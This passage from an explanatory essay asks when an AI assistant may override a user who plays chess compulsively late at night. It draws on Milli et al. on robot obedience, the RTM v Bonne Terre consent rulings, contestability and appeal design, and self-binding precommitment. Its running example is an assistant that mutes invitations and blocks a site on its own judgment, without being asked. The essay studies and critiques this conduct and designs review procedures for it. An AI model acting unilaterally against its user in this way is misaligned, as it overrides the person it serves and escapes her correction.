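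The paper also proposes a way for the robot to detect that its model of the person's preferences is incomplete. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in the simulation, and checks how often an estimate based on a single order would recommend that same order. If the two don't match nearly always, the model probably leaves out something the person cares about, and the robot should continue to obey. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

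Neither side can apply the mathematics directly to Dana's case, because the model assumes a person who errs at random, while a compulsion produces the same error each time. Two hundred identical errors don't cancel out, so a robot that treated them as random would conclude that she loves chess. To do better than follow her orders, the assistant needs a correct model of her compulsion, and she disputes that it has one. But if she is compulsive, an obedient assistant repeats her mistake four nights a week.

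### A gambler's consent in court

In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, judges in England had to decide whether a person's consent to the use of their personal data counts when a compulsion may be behind it. That problem is very similar to the one here, but the case cannot settle what Dana should be able to do because it doesn't concern a right to contest a classification.

RTM, whose name the courts have withheld, was a problem gambler until early 2019. SBC News (2026), a gambling trade publication, put his losses with Sky Betting and Gaming at £45,000 over several years. He sued the company over roughly the last two of those years, claiming that it had tracked and profiled him and sent him targeted marketing without valid consent, and that this had made him gamble and lose more.

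The company had records of RTM's agreement. In April 2017 he clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise and track visitors. That July the company recorded a change in his marketing preferences, and the marketing began two days later. In March 2018 it began asking customers to consent again, and they had to scroll through its terms and privacy notice before ticking boxes. According to the records, RTM ticked them all in April and kept his marketing switched on. He testified that he hadn't read the privacy notice and would have ticked the boxes to make it go away.

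In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour in the High Court. She first considered what he had understood and wanted. If that fell short, she asked whether he had made an autonomous choice about consenting, since a person who freely decides not to read a notice has still made a choice. Finally, she considered what evidence the company had. She thought it could rely on the 2018 procedure for most customers, and she accepted that RTM had wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. But she found his consent too bound up with his craving to gamble to count as freely given. She acknowledged that the case might be finely balanced.

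The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. Lord Justice Warby, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that the test is objective. The company must show that the person did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Both points depend on what passed between the parties and on the general structure of their relationship. The company doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and his individual vulnerability is irrelevant to whether he consented.

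Warby argued partly from the wording of the law, which defines consent as an indication of someone's wishes rather than a state of mind. He also thought the High Court's test was unworkable, because a company could never rule out a hidden addiction or, in an example from the hearing, somebody holding a gun to the customer's head. He noted that the law generally holds people with mental capacity to their unwise and even irrational decisions. The earlier judgment had implied a scale for the quality of consent without identifying its units or threshold. The court also found that the company had not had a fair chance to answer the judge's reasoning, which RTM himself had not put forward.

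Sky Betting and the data protection regulator had both proposed a compromise in which a gambler's vulnerability would matter if the company knew or should have known about it. The Court of Appeal rejected this as a test of consent, but suggested that using the data of someone known to be unable to choose freely might still be unfair. In August 2026 the regulator revised its guidance to match. Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent* explains that a company may now have valid consent from someone it knows to be vulnerable and still break the law by relying on it.

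The judges set aside the finding of liability and held that the case must return to the High Court, but left the exact scope of the remitted case for further argument. RTM's claims that the company treated his data unfairly and broke other data protection principles remain undecided. The reversal may also be overturned. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that RTM received partial permission to appeal on 28 September. One issue he has raised is whether consent has a subjective element.

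Warby's complaint about units and thresholds applies well to Dana's assistant, which would need a scale with both to refuse some overrides as too compulsive. His point about hidden addictions helps her less, because the assistant has already formed a view of her state of mind and is acting on it. Supporters of the override want the assistant to respect Dana's click, but the same principle protected a betting company from a man who said that his clicks should never have counted.

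### The override at twenty to one

Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates the craving he acts on, is the obvious problem for this view. If Dana were like him, she would press the override at 12:40 and regret it by breakfast. The assistant would then help her only on the evenings when she could have managed without it.

Sugden could answer that the user's regret doesn't prove she made a mistake. That answer is reasonable if the assistant started muting invitations on its own initiative, but it sounds perverse if she had asked for help.

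A better reply compares the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a user who presses the override is doing so out of compulsion. Let L be what she loses if the assistant wrongly gives way, and W what a user loses if it wrongly refuses. Giving way does less expected harm when

pL < (1 − p)W.

If p is 0.8, W has to be more than four times L. That is possible with chess, especially if each override lasts one night. The unwilling Dana loses some sleep, while a willing Dana whose overrides never work could lose her friends and any means of correcting the assistant. With poker, L could be a month's rent, and the calculation may give the opposite answer. Mill would probably have refused to do the calculation, since he thought the decision was hers even when she was likely to get it wrong.

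The unwilling Dana also has other ways to protect herself. She can close her chess account, leave the laptop with her partner at eleven, or ask for a delay before any override takes effect, though the override would no longer be immediate. The voucher trials suggest that even small changes in what she gives up by playing late might help. Whether she can judge well enough at that hour to use an override is partly an empirical question, which psychiatrists study in research on denial and decision-making capacity.

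### When somebody earns money from the override

A chess site that sells advertising gains from every late game, and the assistant's maker might take a share. Their designers could adjust the wording, colour and timing of the override button until more people press it. Dana would still make the final decision, but a company would have strongly influenced it.

Gambling companies have an interest in consent being easy to obtain. The owner of Sky Betting told SBC News that the appeal ruling was very important for the whole industry. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that in September 2024 the data protection regulator had reprimanded Bonne Terre, one of the two companies behind Sky Betting, for placing cookies unlawfully.

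Mill had a similar worry about sellers of strong drink. He thought their interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified restrictions on them which would otherwise infringe liberty. So a supporter of the override can leave Dana free to use it and still favour regulating the company that supplies it.

The European rulings that the Court of Appeal relied on suggest what such rules might require. A box that the company has already ticked doesn't count as consent, and a company may undermine a customer's freedom to refuse by making her fill in an extra form. An assistant could keep the override separate from the button that accepts a rematch, explain exactly what the override changes, and make it as easy to decline as to accept. These rules would stop most tricks but do less about the craving, since RTM went through separate screens and ticked the boxes to get rid of them.

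Respect for autonomy can also reduce what a company owes its customers. Barrister Magazine's *High Court narrows gambling-operator duty* describes a claim against the operator of the Betfair betting exchange by the family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in 2021. The judge gave weight to customers' autonomy and rejected a general duty to intervene whenever they show signs of problem gambling. He left room for liability in exceptional cases, such as when a company knows that a customer has a recognised gambling disorder, or when it agrees to a customer's request to be excluded but doesn't exclude them. In that last case, the duty comes from the customer's own request. If Dana had asked her assistant on Sunday to keep her away from chess, her override at 12:40 would contradict that request, and a rule that her word decides would not settle which one to follow.

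## The view that an independent reviewer should decide

One way to settle a conflict between Dana's request on Sunday and her override at 12:40 is to appeal to someone with no stake in tonight's game. The argument for this comes from due process, the legal principle that a government must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes something important from them. Lawyers and computer scientists have been working out what this principle requires when a company's machine makes the decision.

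### What makes a decision contestable

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on checks of whole systems, such as audits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals also need a right to contest decisions about them. They classify such rights along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A rule might give the company three days to answer Dana, while a standard would require an answer within a reasonable time. The second runs from procedural to substantive rights. A procedural right gets Dana a hearing, while a substantive right entitles her to a particular result, such as not being blocked unless the evidence reaches a set level. If users had only a procedural right, a company could answer every appeal on time and reject them all.

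An appeal also comes late, when the decision may already have done harm. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, therefore argues for contestability by design, in which developers make room for challenges at every stage of a system's life. He suggests involving a representative sample of the people concerned during development. For Dana's assistant, the sample might include tournament players and night-shift nurses, who could explain that one in the morning is an ordinary time for them to play. Almada also warns that people who intervene can introduce their own biases, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee a better decision.

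In the Australian submissions, Lyons and colleagues found four matters that somebody has to settle before any appeal: what people can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review follows. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) use Australian administrative law, which lets people challenge government decisions on matters such as visas and welfare, as a model. They explain that a merits review asks whether a decision was right and can replace it, while judicial review asks only whether the process was lawful. Dana needs a merits review, because a reviewer who could check only whether the assistant had followed its own rules could not overturn a classification that followed from a bad rule.

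Kars Alfrink and others combined such proposals into a design framework with five features for the system and six practices for its developers. The features include explanations, human review and tools that let outsiders inspect the system. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes the framework as treating contesting as a continuing relationship between the people a system judges and the people who control it. That suits Dana better than it suits a loan applicant, because the assistant judges her again every night. The paper acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework and that it offers practitioners little guidance.

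Human involvement is also not enough by itself. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or to general opposition to the outcome. A reviewer who glances at Dana's file and confirms the block has intervened without answering her arguments.

### Dana's appeal from start to finish

Suppose the assistant now blocks the chess site from midnight until six as well as muting invitations. With some additions, these proposals give Dana a complete procedure.

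It begins with a notice in which the assistant tells Dana what it has concluded, lists every measure, including the muted invitations, and explains how to appeal. Australian best practice is to let a person respond before an adverse decision, which the assistant could easily do, since a few days' delay would do little harm. According to *Challenging the Machine*, which discusses government use of AI, American due process also requires that the opportunity to challenge a decision suit the person's capacities and circumstances. A notice in the middle of a close game would not suit Dana's circumstances, so the assistant should send it at breakfast.

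The notice should also justify the decision. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) reports a distinction between explanations that describe a decision and explanations that justify it, and only the latter fully support a challenge. A notice that said only "You played after midnight on 17 of the last 30 nights" would describe the decision. Adding "You told us you wanted to be asleep by midnight" would justify it and give Dana something to dispute, since she may have meant only the week before an exam.

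Dana can contest the facts, the label, the assistant's authority or its response. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, add that a person may contest an output, the reasoning behind it, or the whole model. In their example, a system refuses a loan to an applicant who has taken parental leave, because it counts any career break as a gap in employment. Dana may play late because her opponent is a friend abroad who is free only at midnight Dana's time. She could object to the classification, to the step from "late" to "compulsive", or to a model that ignores time zones for all users.

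Dana may want someone else to speak for her, especially if she is ashamed of the habit. Some of the Australian submissions propose letting lawyers and other groups contest decisions on a person's behalf, and allowing class actions. Dana could name a representative in advance, and night-shift players could appeal together. Her partner should not get this role automatically, since the partner's complaint may have led to the classification.

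It may be unclear who has to answer Dana's appeal, because several companies may have contributed to one output. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *From Stem to Stern*, call this the "many hands problem". In Dana's case, the companies might be the assistant's maker, the developer of the underlying model and the chess site. She should be able to send her appeal to the assistant's maker, which can then collect what it needs from the others.

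The reviewer should be a person, because running the same software again would probably give the same answer. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends assessing a human reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Dana's reviewer therefore needs the power to lift the block, the ability to understand the evidence and enough time to read it.

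Dana needs access to that evidence too. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 understands the decision but cannot check the score or produce evidence against it. In Stewart's survey of legal disputes over algorithms, 1 of 11 resolved challenges without access to evidence succeeded, compared with 101 of 109 with at least partial access. Stewart cautions that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes end up in the survey, so it does not show that the challenges that failed without access would have succeeded with it.

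Stewart proposes letting people change a system's inputs to see whether the outcome changes. Dana could ask what the assistant would conclude if she had played the same chess games at seven in the evening, or had spent the same late hours reading novels. If the novels got no label, the company would have to explain why chess did. But if Dana's play is compulsive, she could use the tests to learn how to stay just below the threshold. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives handle access in high-risk areas, and in this case the reviewer could run the tests for Dana. The reviewer would also hear Dana's account, though how much weight to give it is a separate problem.

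The procedure needs a rule for whether the block applies during the review. Two of Kaminski and Urban's case studies show opposite approaches. An American cardholder who disputes a charge may withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, but a person who objects to a copyright complaint must usually wait at least ten working days before the platform restores the material. Lifting the block as soon as Dana appealed would turn the appeal into an override, which she could use every night at 12:40, while keeping it would let the company's decision stand until the review ended. A reasonable compromise is to lift the block from the next morning, keep the bedtime message, and allow no second appeal without new evidence. The reviewer could keep a block in place in urgent cases, which would be more common with poker than with chess.

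The review also needs a time limit. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends short, published deadlines and says that silence should not count as a refusal. The classification should lapse if the reviewer has not answered within a set time, such as a week.

The reviewer may confirm the classification, allow only a lighter measure, or remove the label, and must give reasons that respond to Dana's points. Stewart lists a successful challenge that corrects nothing as a separate failure. For example, a credit bureau might admit an error but leave the record unchanged. If Dana wins, the company must therefore restore her invitations and tell the chess site to delete any flag it received. The company must also ignore the muted weeks when it estimates how much she likes chess.

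Even a correct label should expire, perhaps after three months, because habits change. The company could renew it only with recent evidence. But a block removes much of that evidence, since Dana cannot show restraint on a site she can't open. In the last few weeks before the label expires, the assistant could replace the block with a reminder and see what she does.

Finally, the company should correct the model. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) note that individual challenges can reveal systemic errors. If forty users win their appeals because their opponents live in other time zones, the company should also correct the error for users who never appealed. Abiri also recommends a public register of appeals, outcomes and resulting rule changes. Here, the register would have to leave out anything that identifies a user.

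### How sure the reviewer should be

The reviewer will rarely be certain, so the procedure needs a standard of proof, the level of probability at which a restriction is justified. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that Dana's late games are compulsive. Let w be the cost of restricting a person wrongly and m the cost of missing a real case. Restricting her has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, and leaving her alone has an expected cost of pm. Restriction is therefore better when

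pm > (1 − p)w, or p > w / (w + m).

A needless reminder is a small nuisance, so let w be 1, and let m be 4. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A needless block deprives Dana of her games and her friend's company, so let w be 6 and keep m at 4. The threshold is then 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

Suppose the reviewer puts p at 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.6 for a reminder, 3.6 for a block and 1.6 for doing nothing, so Dana should get the reminder but not the block. If the company attached both measures to one "compulsive" label, any cut-off would give her either both measures (at 0.2, for example) or neither (at 0.6). The assistant should instead keep the probability and compare it with a separate threshold for each measure. Likewise, a reviewer's approval of the reminder does not extend to the block.

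The formula assumes that a measure always works when the classification is right. If so, nobody would need a block, because a reminder would prevent the same harm and do less harm when the classification is wrong. Suppose reminders work in only a quarter of real cases. A reminder then prevents an average harm of 1 per real case instead of 4, and its threshold rises to 0.5. The expected harm is 6(1 − p) with a block that always works and (1 − p) + 3p with a reminder, so the block is better only when p exceeds 0.625.

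All these figures are invented, and in practice much of the disagreement would be about which ones to use. Dana is the best source for w. If the late games are her only regular contact with her friend, w might be 12, and the basic formula would put the threshold for a block at 0.75.

Courts make similar choices without numbers. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered how strong a state's evidence must be to confine someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. It rejected the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 and treats the two errors as equally bad. The court thought wrongful confinement could harm the person much more than the opposite error would harm the state, so it required clear and convincing evidence. A chess block is far less serious than confinement, but the same reasoning supports a higher standard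 for a block than for a reminder.

### Who should have to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It should fall on the company, which made the claim, holds the logs and knows how the classifier works. Otherwise Dana would have to prove that she is not compulsive, and her most convincing proof would be to give up for a month the games she is trying to keep. It is fair to ask her for some support on points that only she can know about, such as her brother's use of the account, but the company should still have to persuade the reviewer overall.

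The company should not decide whether a user's challenge succeeds. Margot Kaminski, whom Lyons and colleagues quote, questions whether a company can provide a fair process when its interests differ from its users'. Those interests can bias the decision for or against the user.

Suppose the assistant's maker takes a share of the chess site's revenue and loses 3 units whenever it blocks someone, rightly or wrongly. For a block with w = 6 and m = 4, its threshold is (6 + 3)/(6 + 4) = 0.9, and it will leave many compulsive users unprotected. Now suppose instead that the maker earns nothing from chess but fears lawsuits, and counts an extra loss of 50 for every real case it misses. Its threshold drops to 6/(6 + 4 + 50) = 0.1, and it will block many contented players. In both cases, the maker can reach these results without being dishonest, by adding its own losses to Dana's.

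For private companies, Abiri proposes an internal appeal unit that is structurally separate from the rest of the business, with a further appeal to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. The British gambling rule requires only a manual review by the company. Abiri observes that well-known outside oversight bodies for online platforms have improved transparency, but their reliance on the companies has limited their independence, their access to data and their influence on what happens after a decision. Abiri considers a second review credible only if the company can't choose which cases the reviewer hears or withhold the record, and if decisions visibly lead to remedies and policy changes.

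If the company could choose among several review firms, a firm that often ruled against it might lose the contract. A regulator could assign the cases instead, and the company could pay the same fee whatever the outcome.

### Cost, privacy and the missing standard

Review would be expensive. Suppose an assistant has ten million users and blocks 2 per cent of them in a month, and 5 per cent of those blocked appeal. At half an hour each, the 10,000 appeals would take 5,000 hours, or about 40 full-time reviewers. If half of the blocked users appealed, the company would need about 400 reviewers. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed also mention fatigue and complacency among human reviewers. A reviewer who is behind schedule may just confirm the assistant's decision.

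One reply is to reserve full review for serious measures. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the procedure due to a person depends on what they stand to lose, how far additional safeguards would reduce mistakes, and what those safeguards would cost. On this approach, users need only an off switch for a bedtime reminder, but they need a reviewer if they are blocked. The expense of review also gives the company a reason to classify people more carefully, but it gives the company an equally good reason to abandon protection altogether, or to prefer changes that users never notice and so never appeal. A right to review that covered blocks but not months of muted invitations would give the company even more reason to prefer such changes.

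The privacy objection is harder to answer. To show that her chess is a hobby, Dana might have to tell a stranger about her sleep, her friendships and perhaps her marriage. Many people would rather put up with the block. Placing the burden of proof on the company helps, because Dana can then win without disclosing anything if the company's evidence is weak. The reviewer should see only the records behind the classification and whatever Dana chooses to add, and should not hold her silence against her. Even so, a stranger would be judging how she spends her evenings, and someone who objects to the assistant doing that is unlikely to be happier when a reviewer does it too.

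There is also no expert standard for compulsive chess, so it is unclear what expertise the reviewer should have. A psychiatrist can assess whether someone has a recognised disorder, but the assistant's label depends partly on what Dana wants. Stewart warns about appeals that lack clear criteria and give reviewers unlimited discretion. Two reviewers could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions, depending on what each thinks of people who stay up late.

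Work on mental health care suggests a partial reply. Tad Hirsch and colleagues (2017) designed a system that evaluates how well psychotherapists deliver therapy, which is also difficult to measure. According to Lyons and colleagues, the designers wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record disagreement, partly because an employer might use the scores "as a blunt assessment tool". They recommended testing to improve the model's accuracy, explanations with confidence scores that people can trace back to the evidence, training for users, and continued monitoring for systemic problems. So people can usefully contest an assessment that depends on judgement. However, therapists are experts in what the system assesses and have a professional vocabulary for arguing about it, while Dana is an expert only on herself, and the dispute is about whether she understands her own behaviour.

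The reviewer can still ask narrower questions. Has Dana ever said, when she wasn't playing, that she wants to play less? Has she tried to stop and failed? Does the assistant treat other late-night hobbies the same way? Published answers from earlier appeals could gradually make decisions more consistent. If the evidence remains inconclusive, the burden of proof means the block ends. The best evidence would probably be something Dana wrote about her evenings before the dispute began, when she had no reason to defend her playing.

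## The view that goals set in advance should decide

If Dana wrote about her evenings before the dispute began, a reviewer could use what she wrote as evidence, or it could settle the dispute without a reviewer. On this view the person decides, as supporters of the override want, but does so in advance, when no opponent is waiting.

The usual model is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Dana's assistant has the same problem at 12:40 a.m., when her request for another game contradicts what she said on Sunday.

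### Why people bind themselves

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) contrasts two hotel guests who both expect to want to watch the late film. The first does what people normally do and makes sure the room has a television. The second asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra for it. Schelling says that people like the second guest act as if two selves took turns in command, each with strong views about what the other does. He includes people absorbed in a novel or a mathematical puzzle, so a chess player would fit too.

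The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, shows how the passage of time alone can produce such a reversal. In his illustration, a person divides the full value of a benefit t periods away by 1 + t. Suppose that a late game is worth 4 to Dana at midnight, a rested morning is worth 10 at 8 a.m., and t counts hours. At noon, she values the game at 4/13 (about 0.31) and the morning at 10/21 (about 0.48), so she plans to go to bed. At midnight, she values the game at 4 and the morning at only 10/9 (about 1.1), so she plays. With these invented figures, she changes her mind at about 7:40 p.m. Elster adds that craving can also depend on cues, as when a former smoker sees somebody light a cigarette. For Dana, the cue might be an invitation to play.

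He lists five ways to guard against a foreseeable change of mind: remove the tempting option, penalise it, reward waiting, delay the choice's effect, or avoid the cues. Dana could tell the assistant to block the chess site at midnight, to donate £20 to a party she detests whenever she plays on, or to mute her invitations. The assistant already mutes them, but unlike Ulysses, Dana has given no such order.

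The law does little to help people bind themselves. Schelling points out that someone who checks into a weight-loss camp can leave whenever they like, whatever they signed on arrival, because a promise to oneself has no legal standing. Dana could likewise uninstall the assistant or play on another phone. A precommitment in her goal profile can only make late chess less convenient, which may be enough if she mostly wants to keep the commitment.

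### A profile Dana can read and edit

A goal profile has to record the evidence for each goal, so that people can later judge how much authority the goal deserves. In the 1990s Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, built a toolkit for user models that stored each belief about a person with the evidence for it. The person could inspect and correct the model. In 2022 Filip Radlinski and colleagues proposed that recommendation systems describe each user in ordinary language, which the user could read and edit. A sentence is easier to correct than a table of weights, but also easier to misread. For example, "Less chess late at night" could mean fewer games, shorter games or an earlier finish.

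Consumer products have included parts of this design. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT that let users view and delete what it had saved about them. Apple's Screen Time, introduced in 2018, let people set a daily limit on an app and then dismiss it with a couple of taps when the time ran out. Users could delete a memory or dismiss a limit at any hour, with immediate effect, so neither feature did much to stop them from reversing an earlier decision.

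Dana's profile might look like this in late September:

| Entry | Written by | Applies to | Written on | Expires | Delay before loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two games after midnight | Dana | Sunday to Thursday nights | 6 September | 6 December | 24 hours, then confirmation between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. |
| Games with my friend abroad don't count towards the two | Dana | One night a week | 6 September | 6 December | Same |
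| Hide strangers' invitations after 11 p.m. | Dana | Every night | 13 September | 13 December | Same |
| Wants to be asleep by midnight | Assistant; Dana tapped "accept" | Every night | 21 September | 21 October | None |

Each entry should state when it applies, because the assistant might otherwise apply it too broadly. If Dana wanted early nights only before an exam, the profile should say so. Each exception should also name the entry it modifies. If the assistant always applied the strictest entry, the two-game limit would override the exception for her friend every time.

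### Tightening now, loosening later

British gambling rules already treat raising a limit differently from lowering one. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* requires companies to let customers cap their deposits over 24 hours, seven days or a month. Customers enter their own figures, and if they set several limits, the most restrictive applies. A customer who sets limits of £10 a day and £100 a week, for example, can deposit only £70 a week.

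A gambling company must lower a limit immediately unless a technical failure prevents it. It may raise one only if the customer asks, waits through a cooling-off period of at least 24 hours, and then actively confirms the change. Companies must also prompt active customers to review their accounts at least every six months. Immediate reductions were guidance until October 2025, when they became a requirement. A requirement that every company offer limits on the gross amount deposited took effect on 30 September 2026, three months later than planned, according to Focus Gaming News' *British gambling operators granted more time to prepare*.

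Suppose Dana has played her two games and at 1 a.m. on Tuesday asks the assistant to raise the limit to five. It keeps the limit and tells her when it will ask again. If it waited exactly 24 hours, the British minimum, it would ask at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, when she might have another opponent waiting and would probably say yes. A 24-hour delay has this weakness for any habit tied to a particular time of day, so the assistant waits until 9 a.m. on Wednesday. Schelling mentions a similar legal precaution, the requirement that some documents, such as marriage licences, be issued only during the day. If Dana confirms, the limit rises to five from Wednesday night.

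Suppose she asks at noon on Tuesday instead. The 24 hours end at noon on Wednesday, she confirms, and the new limit again applies from Wednesday night. The assistant doesn't have to decide which request reflects what Dana really wants, because it asks her again in the daytime and follows her answer. A willing Dana, who would say yes at any hour, misses a night or two of chess because of the delay, while an unwilling Dana keeps her limit.

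If Dana is already thinking clearly when she makes her request at noon, the delay doesn't help her, and she misses Tuesday night's games. A designer could let daytime requests take effect the same evening, but a user whose craving begins at lunch would soon learn to ask during the day. Experiments would have to show how long a delay people need, and how many of them loosen their limits anyway.

Tightening has its own risks. An unwilling Dana who closes her laptop in disgust at two in the morning might ban herself from chess for good. Elster describes a register Missouri set up in 1996 that let compulsive gamblers ban themselves from its riverboat casinos for life. Anyone who signed up and then gambled on board faced a trespassing charge and lost any winnings. A ban of that length may suit a person who has lost a house, but nobody should impose one on herself in a fit of remorse. Schelling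 suggests that if people often made contracts too hastily, the law could require them to ratify each one three times at set intervals. Dana's ban could likewise begin at once, last three days, and continue after that only if she had confirmed it on each day.

The objection that troubles Schelling most is that once people can bind themselves, others can coerce them into doing so. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in custody if she agreed to sterilisation. Dana's partner might insist on a limit, or an employer might ask to see her profile. Her profile should therefore be private by default, and the assistant should ask her to confirm a new limit when she is alone.

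### What psychiatric patients say about binding themselves

Psychiatry has a stronger version of this arrangement. In a self-binding directive, a patient instructs clinicians, while well, to treat her during a future crisis even if she refuses at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, the patient draws up the directive with her treatment team, both sign it, and she cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers. The Netherlands has explicit legislation on such directives, while Germany had none when the study appeared.

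Researchers had seldom asked patients what they thought of the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent in 2017 to 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought it was a good idea to follow a person's advance plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 120 were undecided and 90 opposed it.

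The researchers then studied 565 respondents' written explanations. Of the 463 respondents in this group who supported the directives, 411 said illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Many described a distinct change from one state to another, and some said they became a different person. One respondent, who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

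Of the 65 opponents, 33 raised practical problems, such as a plan that had gone out of date. Twenty-six said that their thinking during an episode could still be valid, and the same number objected on grounds such as autonomy and human rights. One person, somewhat like a willing Dana, enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected psychiatrists to press for hospital treatment anyway.

These figures probably overstate support. Only 5.61 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and the question began with the claim that some people thought such a statement was a good idea. Still, 352 of the 565 respondents had been in hospital for their mental health and 193 had been detained, which means many knew what they were agreeing to.

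The survey offers only limited support for binding Dana. Most respondents who favoured directives pointed to a marked change in their ability to decide, which they had learned to recognise from earlier episodes. At one in the morning, Dana may be tired and absorbed, but she can still follow an argument and win an endgame. A clinician is also involved when a patient writes a directive and when it takes effect, whereas Dana writes her profile alone and the assistant applies it at a set time. A one-night limit on chess needs much less justification than forced treatment, but it has to be justified by something other than incapacity.

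### Why should the earlier Dana rule?

Suppose Dana set her limit in September and by November no longer agrees with it. She has moved to a job that starts at eleven, and she has decided that chess matters more to her than she had admitted. Her earlier self knew less about her present life, and it's not obvious why that self should have any authority over her. Schelling gives the example of a man who arranges to forfeit money if he ever smokes and then learns that he is terminally ill. He may as well smoke, but he has already done everything he can to make backing out of the arrangement impossible.

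In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) questions the authority of past desires. He recalls that for many years when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted to become one even if he later changed his mind. He no longer had the desire, and he thought most of us would deny that it still gave him a reason to write poems. If the strength and duration of a past desire were enough, he would have had to start writing. Dana could likewise deny that her desire for early nights, which was strongest on that Sunday in September, still gives her a reason to go to bed early.

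In an earlier paper, *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, Parfit (1973) argued that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later life can be stronger or weaker, and that past commitments may bind less as those connections weaken. He imagines a young Russian who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she owes her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her from it.

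The example supports both sides. If the middle-aged man is almost a different person, the young man has bound somebody else, which usually requires that person's consent. But the wife may still owe the young man something. The argument hardly applies over two days, because Dana changes very little between setting a limit on Sunday and resenting it on Tuesday, but it becomes a serious objection over several years. An expiry date is therefore a good answer to Parfit, and three months seems short enough for Dana to remain recognisably the person who wrote the entry.

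A change of mind can also happen within a week. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) contrasts two people who expect their preferences to change. The first, a modern Ulysses, is walking home past a bar where his friends are drinking. He expects to want to join them and has reason to distrust that later judgment, so he decides in advance to go home. The second, Mark, is an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive and has noticed that older boys do not. He has no reason to think that his judgment will be worse at sixteen, so he shouldn't bind himself now. Dana's limit is likewise justified when she is tempted to finish a game, but not when she has a new job or has changed her values after careful thought.

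The assistant can't tell directly which of these has happened, but time helps to separate them. Elster describes a clinic in Denver that treated doctors addicted to cocaine. A doctor could write a letter confessing to drug use and asking the state medical board to revoke his licence, and the clinic posted it if he tested positive. To withdraw, he had to submit a notarised declaration and wait two weeks, and if he changed his mind during that time he had to start again. Many patients began this process, but none completed it. Elster doesn't say how many there were, and doctors who agree to write such a letter are probably unusually determined to stop. But a craving seems unlikely to last two weeks without interruption, whereas a new job will still be there.

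The assistant follows the wish that persists. If Dana keeps asking in the daytime for several days, it gives her what she asks for, whatever she wrote in September, so it is slightly misleading to say that the earlier self rules. This removes much of the objection, but the arrangement still favours the daytime. Dana at midnight could complain that nobody asks her to confirm, at one in the morning, the plans she made at noon. Schelling noticed the same bias in his own argument about people who refuse to get out of bed. He wrote only when he was awake, so the self that might prefer bed had no say.

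Schelling reports a reason Elster has suggested for accepting the bias. Usually only one of the two selves plans ahead, while the other thinks about the present episode, and we may be able to identify the authentic self by this difference. Dana, for example, makes rules on Sunday for what she does at midnight, but not the other way round. Schelling himself thinks that both selves can be authentic, in which case the problem is how to treat them fairly, and allowing two games a night may do that better than a ban.

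Some good reasons to lift the limit can't wait until Wednesday. Dana's friend might ring at one in the morning in distress and want to play while they talk. But if Dana could get an exception just by saying she needed one, she could again override the limit at will. The poet Coleridge, who was addicted to opium, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops. When the man tried, Coleridge said a shocking emergency had arisen and threatened to sue him for assault. Dana could avoid this problem by naming exceptions beforehand, as she did for her friend, and by giving herself two passes a month that need no explanation. Even if she used the passes on impulse, she would lose little sleep, and she would never have to convince the AI that an emergency was real.

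Coleridge's man also failed because he worked for Coleridge. Elster argues that a helper must be independent of the person who gives the orders, because that person might otherwise revoke them. The assistant should be independent of the chess site as well.

### When the assistant wrote the goal

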